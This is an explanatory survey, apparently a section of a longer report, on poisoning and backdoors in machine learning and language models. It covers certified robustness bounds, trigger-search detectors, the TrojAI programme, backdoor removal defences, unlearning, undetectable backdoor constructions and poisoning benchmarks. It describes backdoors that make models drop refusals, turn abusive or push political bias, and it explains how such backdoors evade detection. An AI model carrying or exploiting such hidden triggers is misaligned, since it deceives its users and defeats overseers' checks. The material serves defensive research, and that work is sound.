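After training, the developer calculates the range of scores that the model could give each class for a particular input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed attack could have changed the prediction. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the starting parameters, the training settings or the order of the data. It therefore covers replaced examples, but not an inserted document that pushes every later document into a different batch.

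Calculating the ranges usually makes training take less than twice as long. In a test with changed labels on MNIST, it took a few seconds, while training an ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every comparison, and Sosnin and colleagues had to reduce each image to 32 features to get useful ranges.

The method did better when they retrained only the last layer of a small network that detects eye disease in retinal scans. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed a type of disease that the network had not seen before. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch (20% of the scans of the new type) could be wrong, so the developer could be sure that training on the new scans was better than not using them. Protection against triggers was much weaker. Even without poison,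 allowing the attacker to change each pixel value by 0.009 reduced the certified accuracy to below 50%.

### Calculating the exact worst case

A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true. It is complete if it also finds a guarantee whenever one exists. Abstract Gradient Training with simple ranges is sound but incomplete, so when it fails to certify a model, the model may be vulnerable or the ranges may just be too wide.

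In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A variable for each training example is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 otherwise, and equations describe how the model's parameters follow from the data. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while also calculating an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the attack it has found equals that limit, the attack is the worst possible and the limit is an exact guarantee.

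The calculation takes so long that the researchers tested it only on models with a single linear layer. The largest dataset had 320 training examples with ten features each, and the solver had one hour per problem. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, it proved the exact answer only when the attacker could change at most five labels. The number of ways to choose which labels to change rises from about 75 million for five labels to 1.2 billion for six. If time runs out, the upper limit found so far is still a valid guarantee. Range-based methods certified 0% accuracy on these datasets, because a single poisoned example has a large influence when there is so little data.

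An earlier comparison in *Abstract Gradient Training* shows how much longer it takes to calculate precise ranges. The test used a model with ten parameters, trained on 128 points in 14 steps, with one changed label. Simple ranges took 2.2 seconds to calculate and had a total width of 339.7, while the exact ranges took 54 minutes and had a total width of 15.3.

For people who need an answer about only one prediction, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates the smallest set of training labels that would have to change to reverse that prediction. The paper suggests that people could use this set to contest a decision, since it shows which labels may have been responsible.

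### Adding noise to the training data

Randomised smoothing reduces an attack's effect on the output by masking it with random changes. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the training data, trains a model on each copy, and returns the models' most common answer.

Suppose a spam filter's developer randomly reverses each training label with a probability of 40%. If an attacker changes a message's label from spam to legitimate, the probability that it is labelled legitimate after this step rises from 40% to 60%. One changed label can make any given noisy dataset at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. If 1% of training runs would give the wrong answer without the attack, *k* changed labels can raise this to at most 1% × 1.5^*k*. This limit is 38% for nine changes, so most runs still give the right answer, but 58% for ten, so a correct majority is no longer guaranteed.

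A serious drawback is that each model learns from data in which four labels in ten have been reversed. A more precise analysis can certify more changes, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' version for changed labels works only for linear models. The guarantee also applies to the most common answer over many runs, so a developer who releases just one of the models has only a limit on the probability that it gives the wrong answer.

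### How a privacy guarantee weakens

Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε and then add at most δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. For neural networks, developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD, described earlier, which limits each example's effect and adds noise at every training step.

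To find the limit for several poisoned samples, the developer applies this rule once for each. In the form given by *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), the probability that an attack with *k* samples succeeds is at most

*e*^(*k*ε) × (probability without poison) + δ × (*e*^(*k*ε) − 1) / (*e*^ε − 1).

The limit grows exponentially with *k*. The table shows this limit for an outcome that would occur in 1% of training runs without poison, with δ = 0.00001.

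| Poisoned samples | Limit with ε = 0.1 | Limit with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 54.6% |
| 10 | 2.7% | none |
| 25 | 12.3% | none |
| 40 | 55.1% | none |
| 250 | none | none |

"None" means the formula gives more than 100%. To keep the limit below 50% against 250 poisoned samples, the developer would need an ε of about 0.016, even if δ were zero. An ε that small would require a lot of noise and probably make the model much less accurate.

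Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the same reasoning to calculate how many samples an attacker must change. They measured how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. If δ is zero, reducing this distance to a tenth takes at least ln(10)/ε changed samples, or 24 when ε is 0.1 and three when ε is 1, and the attacker can never reduce it to zero. If δ is positive, the proof doesn't rule out reducing it to zero.

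Such limits can apply to overall accuracy or to a single prediction. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) contrasts the guarantee, which covers overall accuracy, with voting, which covers each prediction separately. The formula in the 2022 paper also gives limits for individual predictions, but only for their average over the random noise in training.

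### The gap between proof and experiment

Differential privacy seems to protect models better than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues built attacks against two private training methods, and even these attacks did less damage than the theory allowed. According to the 2023 paper on decision trees, some private neural networks resisted poisoning in settings where the theory gave no guarantee.

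*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the gap exists at least partly because the guarantees were too pessimistic. Earlier certificates described a training method by a single (ε, δ) pair or another rough summary. This paper instead uses the method's privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of training runs and there are only two classes. For any pair (ε, δ) from the profile, the right answer's probability after the attack is at least *e*^(−ε) × (0.9 − δ). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, this bound is only 33%, below the 50% needed to guarantee the prediction. If the same model's profile also contains ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound rises to 70%, which guarantees the prediction.

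The paper proves that its guarantees for DP-SGD are the best possible against attackers who add or remove training examples, if the developer knows only how private the method is and how often each answer occurs. In its experiments, these guarantees were stronger than earlier ones by Liu and colleagues. Better proofs have therefore narrowed the gap. Narrowing it further would require using more information about the particular model and data, or finding stronger attacks.

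Privacy profiles also make it easier to combine different kinds of noise. The developer can add noise to the training process and to each input, then calculate one guarantee against an attacker who both poisons the training data and adds a trigger to an input. The paper did this for DP-SGD and for voting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As with PECAN, the guarantee covers only triggers that change the input slightly.

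### Poison that weakens other certificates

Many developers use randomised smoothing only to protect a finished model from altered inputs. They add noise to each input many times and take the most common answer. If *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ the winner's share of the answers and *p*₂ the runner-up's, no change to the input smaller than

(*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.25, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32, while 60% and 40% give only 0.06.

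This certificate assumes nothing about the training data, so an attacker can poison the data to make the radius smaller. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the pictures of ships in CIFAR-10, using changes too small to see and leaving the labels correct. The average radius for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ship pictures that the model classified correctly with any guarantee fell from 86% to 27%. With two more advanced training methods, the average radius fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27.

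Poison designed for ordinary training reduced an ordinary model's accuracy on the target class from 93% to below 1%, but a model trained on noisy images stayed at 88%. The adaptive attack, which accounted for the noise, succeeded. The certificates remained true after the attack but guaranteed much less. A developer who sees a small radius may conclude that ships are hard to recognise and not suspect that the data was poisoned.

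### Attackers who adapt while the model learns

Most guarantees assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. But if a system keeps learning from its users, as Tay did, an attacker can watch how it changes and choose the next poisoned sample accordingly. For example, if the system is estimating an average, the attacker can see whether the current estimate is too high or too low and push it further in that direction.

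Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a certificate for this situation. Each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, and the attacker knows the current parameters. The certificate limits the average damage over a long period. To calculate it, the developer assigns a score λ to every possible state of the model and finds the largest value, over all states and all poisoned samples, of

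(damage in the current state) + (expected λ after the next update) − (current λ).

When the developer adds this up over many steps, the λ terms cancel except for the first and the last, which barely affect the long-run average. The average damage therefore can't exceed the largest value for one step. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a very high one, and the difficult part is finding a good choice.

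Bose and colleagues managed this only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with attackers controlling 1% to 5% of the examples. They also trained a linear model to predict people's ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answers were, but the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretrained language model that supplied its features. Every attack they tried on the image classifiers did less damage than the certified maximum. The certificates also helped them choose training settings, since a poor choice left the model much more vulnerable.

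### Guarantees in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker with one phone can scale up a malicious update until it outweighs all the other phones' updates. The server can reject oversized updates or take a median instead of an average, but it usually has to see each phone's update to do so, which brings back the privacy problem described earlier.

Differential privacy seems to resolve this conflict, because limiting each user's influence both protects the user's data and restricts an attacker. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* applies the group bound to users, so *k* becomes the number of malicious users, however many examples each has. The limits in the table above also apply here, so the guarantee gives little protection against someone who controls hundreds of accounts.

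Someone still has to limit the size of the updates. If the phones do it, a malicious phone can skip this step, and if the server does it, the server sees the updates. A phone can use cryptography to prove that its update is small without revealing the update, but this requires more computation and doesn't show that the update isn't malicious.

### Model size, data and poison budget

The methods guarantee different things, so their poison budgets are not directly comparable.

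| Method | Models tested | Training data | Poison covered | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss bound after removing outliers | Linear classifiers | 1,800 to 25,000 examples | On images, up to 30% with an ideal filter and 5% with a real one | Average loss |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Small neural networks, in some tests with only the last layers trained | Batches of up to 10,000 examples | About 600 wrong labels per batch in the retinal test | Each prediction |
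| Exact certification | One linear layer | 80 to 320 examples | Five reversed labels, or 50 numerical labels shifted by a limited amount | The exact worst case |
| Differential privacy | Image classifiers | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 39 samples in the example above with ε = 0.1 | Probability of an outcome |
| Certificates for online learning | Linear classifiers | Image pairs and ratings of chatbot answers | 1% to 5% of new examples | Long-run average loss |

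None of these tests comes close to the scale of pretraining a language model. Abstract Gradient Training adds little computing time to training. The larger obstacle is that its ranges get wider with more parameters and more steps, and a language model has billions of parameters and trains for many thousands of steps.

Developers might get stronger guarantees by combining these methods with voting, as Sosnin and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example with 100 models, an attacker had to change 25 votes to force a tie. If the developer could prove that each model withstands four poisoned samples on that input, the attacker would need five for each of the 25 votes, and the result would withstand 124 poisoned samples instead of 24. But each model in a vote trains on little data, and the ranges widen fastest when batches are small.

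## Can a backdoor be blocked, detected or removed during or after training?

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, so it can't filter the data or train several models on separate parts of it and have them vote. It can only examine the model, then trust it, repair it or discard it. Developers who train their own models face the same choice if they suspect that poisoned data got past their filters.

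### Reconstructing the trigger

Early detectors for image classifiers, such as Neural Cleanse, tried to reconstruct the trigger. For each label *t*, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image *x* then becomes

(1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ.

Over a batch of clean images, the search minimises

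(average loss for label *t* on the altered images) + λ × (sum of the mask's values).

The first term is small when the model labels the altered images *t*, and the second is small when the pattern covers few pixels. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest pattern that forces a classifier to output each label, and flags labels whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the pattern covers 84 to 116 pixels for nine of them but only 12 for "speed limit". The median size is 99 pixels and the median distance from it is 8, which Neural Cleanse multiplies by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. "Speed limit" is therefore (99 − 12) / 11.9 = 7.3 deviations below the median, beyond the threshold of 2. The defender can then add the reconstructed pattern to clean images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune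 the model on them until it ignores the pattern.

Searching for a trigger is much harder in language models than in image models. Pixel values can change gradually, so the search can improve a pattern in small steps, but a word can only be swapped for another word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^14 possible three-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a topic or a writing style.

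The defender doesn't know which output to look for, either. A defender can try all 43 labels of a traffic sign classifier, but a language model might have learned to insult people, write insecure code or praise a product. Finding a string that reliably makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because such strings exist for clean models too.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest test of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give its final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The programme assumed that an outside supplier had trained the model and that the defender never saw the training data.

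NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round they published some models, labelled clean or poisoned, which research teams used to develop detectors. The teams then sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them without internet access on models the teams had never seen. NIST held back other models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. In later rounds it published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, because a real defender seldom has hundreds of examples.

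The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Looking for traces in the parameters

Some teams looked for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, without running the model on any input. Many image classifiers, for instance, have one row of weights per label in their last layer. A backdoor's trigger has to produce its target label on almost any image, whatever the image's other features, so that label's row tends to have an unusually large sum.

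Other methods calculated many such statistics and trained a second classifier on them to tell clean models from poisoned ones. The table compares the AUC of two methods that use only the parameters with the best result from any other method, where the report includes one.

| Type of model | Statistics of the weights | Linear classifier on the weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
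| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.72 to 0.99 | – | – |

These methods are fast, but they worked less well on larger models, where a backdoor can be spread across more parameters. They also depend on how the supplier trained the model. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the defender can subtract the original parameters and examine only the changes. If the supplier trained it from scratch, the same neuron can end up in a different position in every model, which makes the models hard to compare. Sorting the weights by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers trained this way and from 0.44 to 0.90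 on one set of traffic sign classifiers.

### What trigger search achieved

Reese and colleagues consider trigger search "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. It takes far more computation than analysing weights, but it can find the trigger itself, which is better evidence than a suspicious statistic.

Several teams improved on Neural Cleanse. One program, K-Arm, cut scanning time 62% to 99% by concentrating on the labels whose patterns are shrinking fastest instead of finishing the search for every label. Another team worked on models that answer questions about pictures and misbehave only when both the picture and the question contain a trigger. Searching for both triggers together raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

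False alarms were a persistent problem because, when two classes look very similar, a small pattern can make an unpoisoned model mistake one for the other. To reduce these errors, Ex-Ray compares the features that a reconstructed trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes, and dismisses the trigger if they largely match. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

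Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned natural shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, much like the classifiers that linked antlers with deer.

### Large language models in TrojAI

Only 194 of the models were large language models, and these had up to 9 billion parameters. In one round, four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models.

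One successful method looked for memorised text instead of triggers. If a model has memorised a trigger together with its response, the response *y* is much more likely after the trigger *x* than elsewhere. The method scores text by

*P*(*x*, *y*) × log( *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)·*P*(*y*)) ),

which is high when the two parts occur together far more often than chance would predict. It would probably do worse against a backdoor without a fixed response, such as one that makes the model comply with any harmful request.

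The perfect scores also depended on strong backdoors. NIST had included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weak backdoors had much less effect on detectors for the smaller question-answering models, which typically lost less than 0.05 in AUC. A trigger that works only a third of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly.

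TrojAI leaves several other problems open. Detectors often needed substantial changes before they worked on another type of model, and many were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The programme did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or speech, and its language models were small compared with the best commercial ones. Reese and colleagues call for more theory on why some backdoors are harder to find than others.

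### Repairing a model is harder than flagging it

A defender who detects a backdoor may not want to discard an expensive model. In its last year, TrojAI therefore added rounds in which teams had to repair models. It scored them by

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept).

For language models, NIST measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for NIST's example code. The entry that suppressed the attacks most still left an attack success rate of 40.5%, and its models scored 25% on MMLU, about what random guessing would score on its four-option questions. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

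### Planting a second backdoor as a defence

Three newer defences report much lower attack success. In each, the defender deliberately plants a backdoor and uses it against the unknown one.

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the developer plants a harmless backdoor to bypass the attacker's. Suppose a developer is training a model to label film reviews as "negative" or "positive", and poisoned samples have taught it to answer "negative" whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the samples and gives them two new labels that mean the same as the old ones. Once the model is in use, the developer adds the same trigger to every review and accepts only the new labels. The attacker's phrase is linked to the old "negative", so it has much less influence on the new labels. For tasks with written answers, the developer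 puts a fixed prefix before each answer instead of changing labels.

They tested this on models including the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, against six attacks that mostly poisoned 2% of the data. The attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to between 0% and 2% on news articles, but was still as high as 20% on customer reviews. Another defence, a filter that deletes unusual words from the input, worked against a rare trigger word, but an attack that inserted a whole sentence still succeeded about 94% of the time on film reviews.

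P2P doesn't remove the attacker's backdoor. The poisoned samples remain in the training data, so the backdoor presumably still works on any input without the harmless trigger. The method therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that releases the parameters. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that if some of the samples that receive the harmless trigger are poisoned, they could link the attacker's phrase to the new labels as well.

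### Merging the two backdoors

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, try to destroy the attacker's backdoor. During training, the defender plants four triggers, such as "mn", each of which makes the model write a fixed sequence of unrelated words. This is meant to make the model handle all the triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples and on copies of them that contain the planted triggers, using the loss

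(loss on clean examples) − 0.1 × log σ( *p*(normal answer) / *p*(planted answer) ).

Both probabilities are for an instruction that contains a planted trigger, and σ converts their ratio into a number below 1. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more likely relative to the planted one. If the backdoors have merged, this training also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

Some evidence suggests that the defender's and attacker's backdoors do merge. Before the second stage, the defender's triggers sometimes caused the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's words. The two kinds of trigger also caused changes inside Llama 2 that overlapped far more than random directions would.

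Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the training data so that a trigger made the model abusive or made it refuse to answer. After a defence that used 128 clean examples, no attack on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) or Qwen3 (8 billion) succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. After fine-tuning on those examples alone, most of the attacks on Llama 2 still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

However, the results depended heavily on how many triggers the defender planted. In a smaller Qwen3 model, attacks that made the model abusive almost never succeeded when the defender had planted four triggers, but succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time with six. Kim and Lee suggest that planting too many triggers trains the model to react to anything odd in its input. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success rate, so they might choose the wrong number of triggers without noticing.

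### Removing a dummy backdoor

Both of these defences have to be in place when the model trains on the poisoned data. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that also works after training, as long as the defender can guess what the attacker wants the model to do.

Suppose a chat model complies with harmful requests if they are written in the style of Shakespeare. The defender doesn't know about the style but suspects a backdoor that switches off refusals. The defender trains the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", while continuing to refuse harmful requests without it. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic" too. If the two backdoors use the same internal mechanism, this second round of training disables both.

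To test whether they do, Iwahana and colleagues calculated how much a trigger *t* changes a layer's activations *h* on average:

average over prompts *x* of [ *h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*) ].

They compared these changes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles. Between a word trigger and a style or sentence-structure trigger, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors lead to similar answers.

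On three finished models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method reduced attack success from 55–93% to at most 7%. The dummy trigger seems to be essential, because attacks still succeeded 24% to 88% of the time after Llama 3.1 was trained on refusals without it. Each rate comes from only 99 prompts, though, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords.

| Defence | When the defender acts | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on ability |
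|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | During training, and on every input | 85% to 100% | 0% to 20% | Maths accuracy between 2.5 points lower and 3.5 higher |
| Kim and Lee | During and after training | 36% to 96% | 0% to 4% | 1.5 to 14 points fewer instructions followed correctly than by a clean model |
| Iwahana and colleagues | After training (also possible during it) | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Helpfulness between 0.6 lower and 0.2 higher on a ten-point scale |

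The table shows that these methods can reduce a model's ability, but it doesn't rank them because the attacks and tests differ. Kim and Lee compare their results mainly with the poisoned model, which the attack had often already made less capable. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about a tenth, from around 4.6 to 4.1.

The two 2026 papers also report conflicting results on how similar the planted backdoor must be to the attacker's. Kim and Lee planted triggers that made the model produce meaningless words, and removing them also disabled the attacker's backdoors for abuse and refusal. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor for insults, removing it did not reliably disable the attacker's backdoor for harmful requests. One difference is that Kim and Lee always planted their triggers alongside the attacker's, which may have helped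 the backdoors merge. Testing both methods on the same poisoned models would help explain why the results differ.

An attacker who knows about these defences might be able to avoid them. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that an attacker could design a backdoor that changes the model's activations in a different direction from the dummy, but they did not test this.

### When the supplier is the attacker

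Most removal methods were developed to counter attackers who can poison only a little data. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested two of them against a dishonest supplier who controls the whole training process. They planted biases about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI by poisoning 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data, and ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The trigger was a particular word in some attacks and the topic itself in others.

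Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model's answers scored 0.13, while those produced under the strongest attack, which used the topic as its trigger, averaged up to 0.48. Attempts to make the answers more positive had little effect, partly because the original model's answers on these topics were already positive.

The first removal method, CROW, fine-tunes the model so that its activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. It left much of the strongest negative bias in place and substantially lowered the model's MMLU score. Iwahana and colleagues also found that attacks still succeeded 76% to 91% of the time after CROW was applied.

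The other method, CleanGen, leaves the model as it is and checks each token as it is generated. If the model gives a token a much higher probability than a trusted second model does, CleanGen replaces it with one from the second model. This removed most of the bias without lowering MMLU scores, but running two models doubles the computation. The test also favored the defender, because the trusted model was the original Llama 2 from which Das and colleagues had made the poisoned version. A company with the clean original could often use that instead.

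### Unlearning known poison

If a developer discovers which training examples were poisoned, they can remove the examples' influence by retraining the model without them, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Machine unlearning methods are meant to achieve nearly the same result by adjusting the finished model, for example by training it to do worse on the poisoned examples and well on the rest.

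*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of indiscriminate and targeted attacks, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Pawelczyk and colleagues also added known random noise to some training examples and checked whether the model still carried a statistical trace of it after unlearning. This can reveal influence that an accuracy test would miss. One explanation they considered is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean examples doesn't reverse the change.

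Developers also rarely find all the poisoned data. Goel and colleagues (2024) found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that most unlearning methods, including full retraining, worked only if the developer had identified most of the manipulated data. One would expect this if a few hundred remaining samples can be enough to create a backdoor.

Later work has therefore tried to find more of the poison first. *Delta-Influence* (Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single input that an image classifier misclassifies because of the attack and uses it to trace the poisoned training images. Retraining without those images removed the attack. Like other forms of influence estimation, though, the method works only after someone has noticed the attack.

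The defences that plant a second backdoor avoid this problem because the defender knows every sample used to create it. Retraining without any of the poisoned samples is certain to remove the attacker's backdoor, but experiments are needed to find out whether removing the defender's backdoor also removes the attacker's.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may never find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

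In their first construction, the trainer adds a hidden digital signature check to the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. The trainer has the private key, so they can sign any input by changing it slightly. A tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. Someone who can read the parameters might still notice the check.

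The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model whose features are chosen at random before training. The dishonest trainer draws these features from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, then trains normally on clean data. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

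Both constructions require control over the model's code or its random numbers. Someone who only publishes poisoned web pages controls neither, so the result doesn't show that backdoors from poisoned data are undetectable. It matters most to companies that buy or download models, the situation TrojAI studied. No test can guarantee that a supplier's model is free of backdoors, and inspecting the training set wouldn't reveal the second kind, because it uses clean data.

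A defender may nevertheless be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how this works when the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function *f* with *f*(0) = 0. Then

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. To get the answer for *x*, the defender picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts. If *r* is random enough, both questions look random to the model, so a trigger in *x* no longer has any effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and the defender can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

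The method works on any model that is usually right, however its trainer hid the backdoor, and it doesn't require access to the parameters. But the task must have a rule that lets a defender work out the answer to one question from the answers to random others. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and functions that a few simple periodic patterns describe well. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for photographs or text.

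## Why is there no standard benchmark for poisoning robustness?

Nobody can say which backdoor defence works best, because researchers have tested them on different models, attacks and amounts of poison. A benchmark would let everyone test under the same conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built one for attacks on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and found that ordinary changes to a test could make a strong attack nearly useless.

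### The same attacks under equal conditions

"Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?" studied four clean-label attacks. Feature collision and convex polytope make a network misclassify one particular picture, the target. Convex polytope uses several poisoned pictures whose representations inside the network surround the target's. The other two attacks plant backdoors triggered by a small patch. The poisoned training pictures carry the patch in the clean-label backdoor, while in the hidden-trigger backdoor it appears only when the model is in use.

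The original papers tested these attacks in ways that were hard to compare. Two used variants of AlexNet, a 2012 network that few developers would still choose. The paper on hidden triggers included only ten trials on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, but with 100 trials and randomly chosen pictures. They then changed one condition at a time and measured how often each attack succeeded.

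| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training methods | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| A common network (ResNet-18) | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Smaller changes to the poisoned pictures | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Different datasets for pretraining and fine-tuning | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
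| A network the attacker doesn't know | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Standard training here includes randomly flipping and cropping the images, which most developers already do. For convex polytope, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%. Two of the figures match the original ones because the original tests already met the condition.

Dataset size mattered too, even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 pictures to 50,000, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack a researcher finds stronger therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

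Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common rules. In one test, the attacker could make small changes to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and the developer trained a network from scratch. All four attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Witches' Brew, a newer method, averaged 26%, with 45% on the type of network the attacker had prepared for and 8% on one of the others. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2% of the time in this test, but 85% when the developer reused a network the attacker knew and trained just its last layer. The ranking of attacks therefore depended on the test, and the benchmark did not include defences.

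### Four later benchmarks

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added defences and ran more than 11,000 combinations of attack, defence, model, dataset and amount of poison, all on image classifiers. Three other benchmarks cover language models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned the human preference data used in post-training. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of backdoor and added a set of defences in May 2025. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned fine-tuning data without triggers.

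| | BackdoorBench | PoisonBench | BackdoorLLM | PoisonForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 image classifiers | 22 language models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 6 main language models, up to 70 billion parameters | 12 language models, 2 to 32 billion parameters |
| Training stage | Training of the classifier | Preference training | Mostly fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Attacks | 12 | 2 kinds, with several targets each | 8, of which 5 poison data | 1 kind, in 24 variants |
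| Defences | 16 | None in the main experiments | 7, on one model | None |
| Poison budget | 0.1% to 10% | 3% or 5% | Up to 400 examples, or half the data, for jailbreaking | 10 examples (1%), with one test of 20 |
| Main measures | Attack success, clean accuracy, correct answers despite the trigger | Attack success, behaviour without the trigger | Attack success with and without the trigger, text quality | Attack success, leakage to other tasks, general ability |
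| Does the attacker adapt to each defence? | No | No defence to adapt to | No | No defence to adapt to |

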